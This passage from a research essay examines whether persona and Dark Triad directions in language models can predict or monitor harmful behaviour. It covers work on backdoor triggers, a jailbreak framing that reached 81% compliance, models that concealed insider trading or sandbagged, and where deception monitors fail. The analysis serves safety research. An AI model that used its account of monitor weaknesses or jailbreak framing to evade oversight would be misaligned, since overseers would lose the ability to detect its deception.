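The shared part is a multiple of e, so researchers would test the breadth of its effects by measuring exploitation, callousness, aggression, deception and malicious advice separately and comparing the profile with the one that p produces. If e alone accounts for the harm caused by p, the shared part should reproduce nearly all of that harm in every category.

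Researchers need to test the remainder on behavior characteristic of the trait. For psychopathy, that could be harmful choices that bring an immediate gain despite a clear risk of punishment. For Machiavellianism, they could adapt Jones and Paulhus's coin-flip experiment and give the model a chance to cheat, with and without a warning that someone will check. A Machiavellian remainder should increase cheating mainly when there is no warning. The single-direction view would be supported if the remainders had no more effect than random vectors, whereas a different pattern of behavior from each remainder would suggest that the traits have separate parts.

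One complication is that later layers can recreate what researchers have removed. Steering along r adds nothing along e at the chosen layer, but the model may respond to r by moving toward e a few layers later. In that case r would be another entrance to the same gateway and not a separate source of harm. To rule this out, researchers could also remove the "evil" part of the activation at every later layer:

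h' = h − (h · e)e

Here e is the unit-length "evil" direction for that layer. If the remainder still produced the trait's characteristic harm, that harm would not depend on "evil". The same check would help with Gemma 2, where we don't yet know whether the three strongest features act separately or all lead to one persona.

The remainders of different traits can also overlap. Suppose Machiavellianism, m, has a cosine of 0.6 with "evil" as well. The cosine between the two traits is then:

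cos(p, m) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × cos(remainders) = 0.36 + 0.64 × cos(remainders)

If the remainders are at right angles, the two traits have a cosine of 0.36, and "evil" accounts for all of their overlap. If the traits have a cosine of 0.9, the remainders must have a cosine of about 0.84, so the traits share a large component outside the "evil" direction. That component could be a dark core without the villainy, closer to the one psychologists describe in ordinary people.

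## Whether reading a trait direction predicts harmful behavior

Even if researchers isolated the part of a psychopathy direction that causes harm, it might not work as a monitor. A monitor only measures the model's own projection onto the direction, so it helps only if that projection is higher when the model behaves badly than when it doesn't. Berg and Lulla made Llama choose more exploitative options by raising three features, but their experiment doesn't show whether those features are more active when unsteered Llama exploits someone.

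### Why steering and reading can disagree

Suppose harm depends on the projection p and on other causes u that are unrelated to p:

harm = βp + u

Steering experiments estimate β, the change in harm for each unit of projection. Monitoring depends on the correlation between p and harm across ordinary conversations, which also reflects how much p and u vary:

r = βσₚ / √(β²σₚ² + σᵤ²)

Suppose harm equals βp + u, where p is the model's position along the trait direction and u is the effect of everything else, uncorrelated with p. If β = 2 and the standard deviations of p and u are σₚ = 0.5 and σᵤ = 3, steering by 5 units along the direction raises harm by 10. But the correlation between p and harm across ordinary conversations is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, because these conversations hardly move the model along the direction.

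The projection can also predict harm without causing it. A prompt that assigns a villain's role might separately raise both the projection and the harm. The projection would then predict harm wherever such prompts cause it, even if β is zero and steering has no effect.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested reading and steering on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, in *The Geometry of Lies*. Their persona direction is the difference in means between deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, and honest ones, such as whistleblower. A wider version added ten roles about admitting or denying knowledge. They also trained a probe on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions.

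The reading test scored lies and honest answers from five datasets. The AUROC below is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance level. The steering test used 27 scenarios in which the model has a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. Without steering, the model's average disclosure score was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Direction | AUROC, average of five datasets | Change in disclosure under steering |
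|---|---|---|
| Persona, wider version | 0.899 | −0.28 |
| Persona, original version | 0.798 | −0.28 |
| Trained probe | 0.778 | −0.09 |

The extra roles improved detection without changing the effect of steering. The probe detected lies nearly as well as the original persona direction, but steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect (95% interval −0.22 to +0.04). The steering test used one strength, one answer per scenario and an AI model's judgments of disclosure, so the size of the gap between detection and steering is uncertain.

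### The "evil" vector across prompts and fine-tuning runs

Chen and colleagues report that projections onto the "evil" vector follow changes in a model's personality during use, and that shifts along it during fine-tuning correlate strongly with changes in the trait. They fine-tuned on datasets designed to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, so the runs differed greatly by design. The correlation shows that the vector can separate harmful training runs from harmless ones, but not that it can pick out one harmful answer among many from the same model.

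A contrast between conditions can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose we pool equal numbers of responses from two conditions whose averages differ by D standard deviations on both projection and harm. If the two measures are unrelated within each condition, the pooled correlation is:

r = (D²/4) / (1 + D²/4)

With D = 6, this is 9/10, or 0.90, although the projection has no value for ranking responses within either condition.

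*Neural Transparency* (2025) compares persona scores with the trait level that a language model wrote into system prompts, using five prompts at each of five levels. The relationship was linear overall but weak for hallucination. A good fit with the requested level shows that the vector registers instructions, but it doesn't show whether the model follows them.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues used the "evil" vector to detect when fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every ten steps. At each checkpoint, they averaged the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

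They compared the "evil" vector with a monitor built from seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They calibrated both on four datasets and tested them on three others.

| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil", linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven traits, linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
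| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

A random forest can fit nonlinear relationships. The seven traits also beat "evil" with gradient boosting, another nonlinear method, missing 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints with 11.6% false alarms. They had no clear advantage with a linear fit. The choice of traits also mattered, since a random forest using seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

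Much of this test still amounts to telling datasets apart, because all 12 runs on one of the three test datasets stayed harmless and all 24 runs on the other two became dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues therefore added a control in which the harmful and harmless runs used the same prompts about extreme sports and differed only in the answers. In this control, the seven-trait monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones, so it responds to more than the topic of the training data.

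However, it gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where misaligned answers crossed the threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four.

### Screening training data

Chen and colleagues also used the vector before fine-tuning, to find training examples that would make a model worse. For each prompt, they compared the activation on the dataset's answer with the activation on the model's own answer:

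projection difference = v · (a_dataset − a_model)

A large positive difference means the training answer lies further along the trait direction than the answer the model would have written before fine-tuning. The average difference across a dataset predicted how strongly the model expressed the trait after fine-tuning on it.

They then applied the method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring samples expressed the trait more than models fine-tuned on random samples. The pattern held after another language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. This is stronger evidence than the constructed datasets because the samples came from one ordinary source. The test still compares selected extremes, so it doesn't measure how well the score ranks typical samples.

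In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or mistaken. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model and measured how evil it was. Projection worked well for medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resemble the questions used to measure evil, but was much less reliable for mistaken math solutions. The simplest version, which omits the model's own answer from the formula, sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all.

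Kowal and colleagues found a more practical use for the method in filtering OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of the data that ranked safest by the simplest projection gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so part of this benefit may come from training on less data. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for a standard method that estimates each example's effect on the weights.

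### A Machiavellianism projection

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, come closest to testing a Dark Triad projection. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about math, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

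They then had each fine-tuned model answer 50 neutral questions and projected the answers onto eight persona vectors. The projections for Machiavellianism, dishonesty and overconfidence shifted most, and they shifted further when the training data was more wrong. Across training runs, models with a higher Machiavellianism projection were therefore more misaligned. But more wrong training data increased both, so the correlation could come entirely from differences between levels of wrongness.

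A second experiment kept the false claim the same and varied how the training data presented it. For each of 12 facts, one dataset came from instructing the model to assert a false version, and the other came from describing a coherent world in which that version was true. Training on the first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected the two false datasets through the original model and found similar scores on all eight vectors, including "evil". Both scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The vectors detected the false data, which two ordinary content filters almost never did, but they didn't predict which of the two datasets would do more damage.

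A probe for truth predicted misalignment better. Misalignment was highest in models that asserted the false claim while still representing the true one as true. For the instructed data, the correlation between this retained representation of the truth and misalignment was .96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. Unlike the data screen, this measure requires fine-tuning the model first.

The second experiment tested projections of the training data, so the fine-tuned models' own Machiavellianism projections might still have distinguished the two versions. The experiment also measured general misalignment, without scoring manipulation of people separately. No published study appears to have tested whether a Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy projection predicts deception or manipulation in individual conversations.

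### "Evil" projections and jailbreaks

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, looked at projections during individual responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on malicious answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. They also trained versions that give malicious answers only when the prompt begins with a trigger phrase, using 500 malicious examples with the trigger and 500 benign ones without it.

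Su and colleagues measured projections in the Qwen models trained on health questions. In the version with a trigger, the trigger sharply raised both the projection onto "evil" and a judge's rating of how evil the response was. Without the trigger, both stayed near their starting levels. Su and colleagues describe the relationship between the two measures as clear and monotonic but give no correlation coefficient. The gap between triggered and untriggered responses could produce this pattern by itself. Correlating the two measures among triggered responses alone would show whether the projection tracks how evil each response is.

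The test of training data has the same problem. Examples from the malicious dataset shifted the model further toward "evil" than examples of merely incorrect advice did, and they led to more evil responses. With only two datasets, most of the apparent relationship may come from the difference between them.

For the jailbreak test, the researchers wrapped harmful requests in prompts that suited the model's new character, such as by telling it that it was intellectually superior and ethically unconstrained. On 100 harmful requests, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave usable help 81% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Responses to successful jailbreaks projected much further onto the "evil" direction than responses to direct requests that had failed.

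This comparison changes both the wording of the prompt and the outcome. A prompt about being ethically unconstrained might raise the projection whether or not the model complies. Su and colleagues could separate the two effects with their own data, because 81% of the jailbreaks succeeded and 19 of the same kind failed. If the projection were higher for the successful jailbreaks than for the failed ones, it would reflect more than the type of prompt.

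Su and colleagues also averaged activations over the whole response, so the projection partly measures malicious text that the model has already written. To predict a harmful response, researchers would need to read the activation at the end of the prompt. They acknowledge that their evidence from persona vectors is correlational.

### Probes trained on deception

Researchers can also train a probe on labeled examples of honest and deceptive answers, without using personality traits. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in 2025 and tested their probes on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) describe the results as strong in several settings but not robust enough for the probes to be the only defense.

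The main weakness of deception detectors is new kinds of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that common detectors often fail when the type of lie changes, particularly if nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. Training a separate probe for each type helps only partly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for a given type ranked in the top three on that type in only 8 of 16 cases.

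Mahadik and Skapars used persona vectors to try to help probes generalize to new datasets. They reduced each activation to its projections onto the three main directions of variation among deceptive and honest roles, then trained probes on those three numbers. In two small Llama models, these probes generalized better than probes trained on full activations. Al Zami and colleagues found the opposite in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the three-number probes had an average AUROC of 0.639 on new datasets, compared with 0.732 for the full-activation probes.

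The wider persona direction did much better, at 0.916. But when Al Zami and colleagues left out one unusual dataset, a probe trained on several kinds of lies did about as well (0.915 against 0.917). Without that dataset, a sycophancy direction scored 0.936, although none of the roles used to create it was deceptive. On Qwen2.5-72B, the wider persona direction averaged 0.441 across the datasets, which is worse than guessing.

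In the unusual dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking from the text alone whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared true and false uses of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On this comparison, the wider persona direction scored 0.721, while random directions scored as high as 0.733. The direction was therefore mostly detecting denial wording in this dataset, much as the "Yes" and "No" probes described earlier could detect the answer word.

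Roles such as spin doctor and cover-up operator are close to Machiavellianism, so a Machiavellianism projection could easily have the same weakness. Testing it would also require reliable labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, because it is hard to establish that a model is deceiving strategically.

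### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of deceptive conversations with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. In a million conversations, 100 are deceptive and the monitor catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest conversations. The share of alerts that are correct is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be correct. Existing detectors also catch less than the 90% assumed in this example. When Al Zami and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested at that level caught more than 47% of lies on any model. With a 47% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, about 0.5% of alerts in this example would be correct.

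A small difference in AUROC can mean a large difference in the share of alerts that are correct. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, the "evil" vector had an AUROC of 0.939 and the best seven-trait monitor had an AUROC of 0.989. Dangerous checkpoints made up 46% of the test set. If they made up only 1% and the error rates stayed the same, 3.7% of the "evil" vector's alerts would be correct, compared with 33% of the seven-trait monitor's.

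A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the deception example, it flags 10,089 of a million conversations, which a slower and more accurate system could then examine. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use probes this way.

### What a trait projection would have to add

A trait projection could be useful as a second filter, but only if it adds information the deception probe lacks. Suppose it keeps 80% of the deceptive conversations and 10% of the honest ones among the 10,089 flagged. That leaves 72 deceptive and about 1,000 honest conversations, so 6.7% of the remaining alerts are correct. If the projection instead responds to the same wording as the probe and keeps 80% of both, the share of correct alerts stays at 0.9%.

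Combining two scores doesn't always improve detection. When Al Zami and colleagues combined their persona direction with a direction for whether the model knows an answer, the share of lies caught on Llama at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 47% to 38%. To show that adding a Dark Triad projection helps, researchers would need to compare the deception probe alone with the probe plus the projection, on new conversations and at the same false alarm rate. They should also try adding the "evil" vector or a random direction instead, in case either works as well.

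A psychopathy or Machiavellianism projection might be more useful for detecting harm that involves no lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many probes presented as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies. There is no particular reason to expect such a probe to flag a model that pressures a vulnerable user into a bad purchase using only true statements. Researchers could test the projection by giving a model a sales task in which every claim is true but the product suits only some customers. If the projection were higher when the model pressured customers the product didn't suit than when it advised them honestly under the same instructions, it would be detecting something that a lie detector isn't designed to find.
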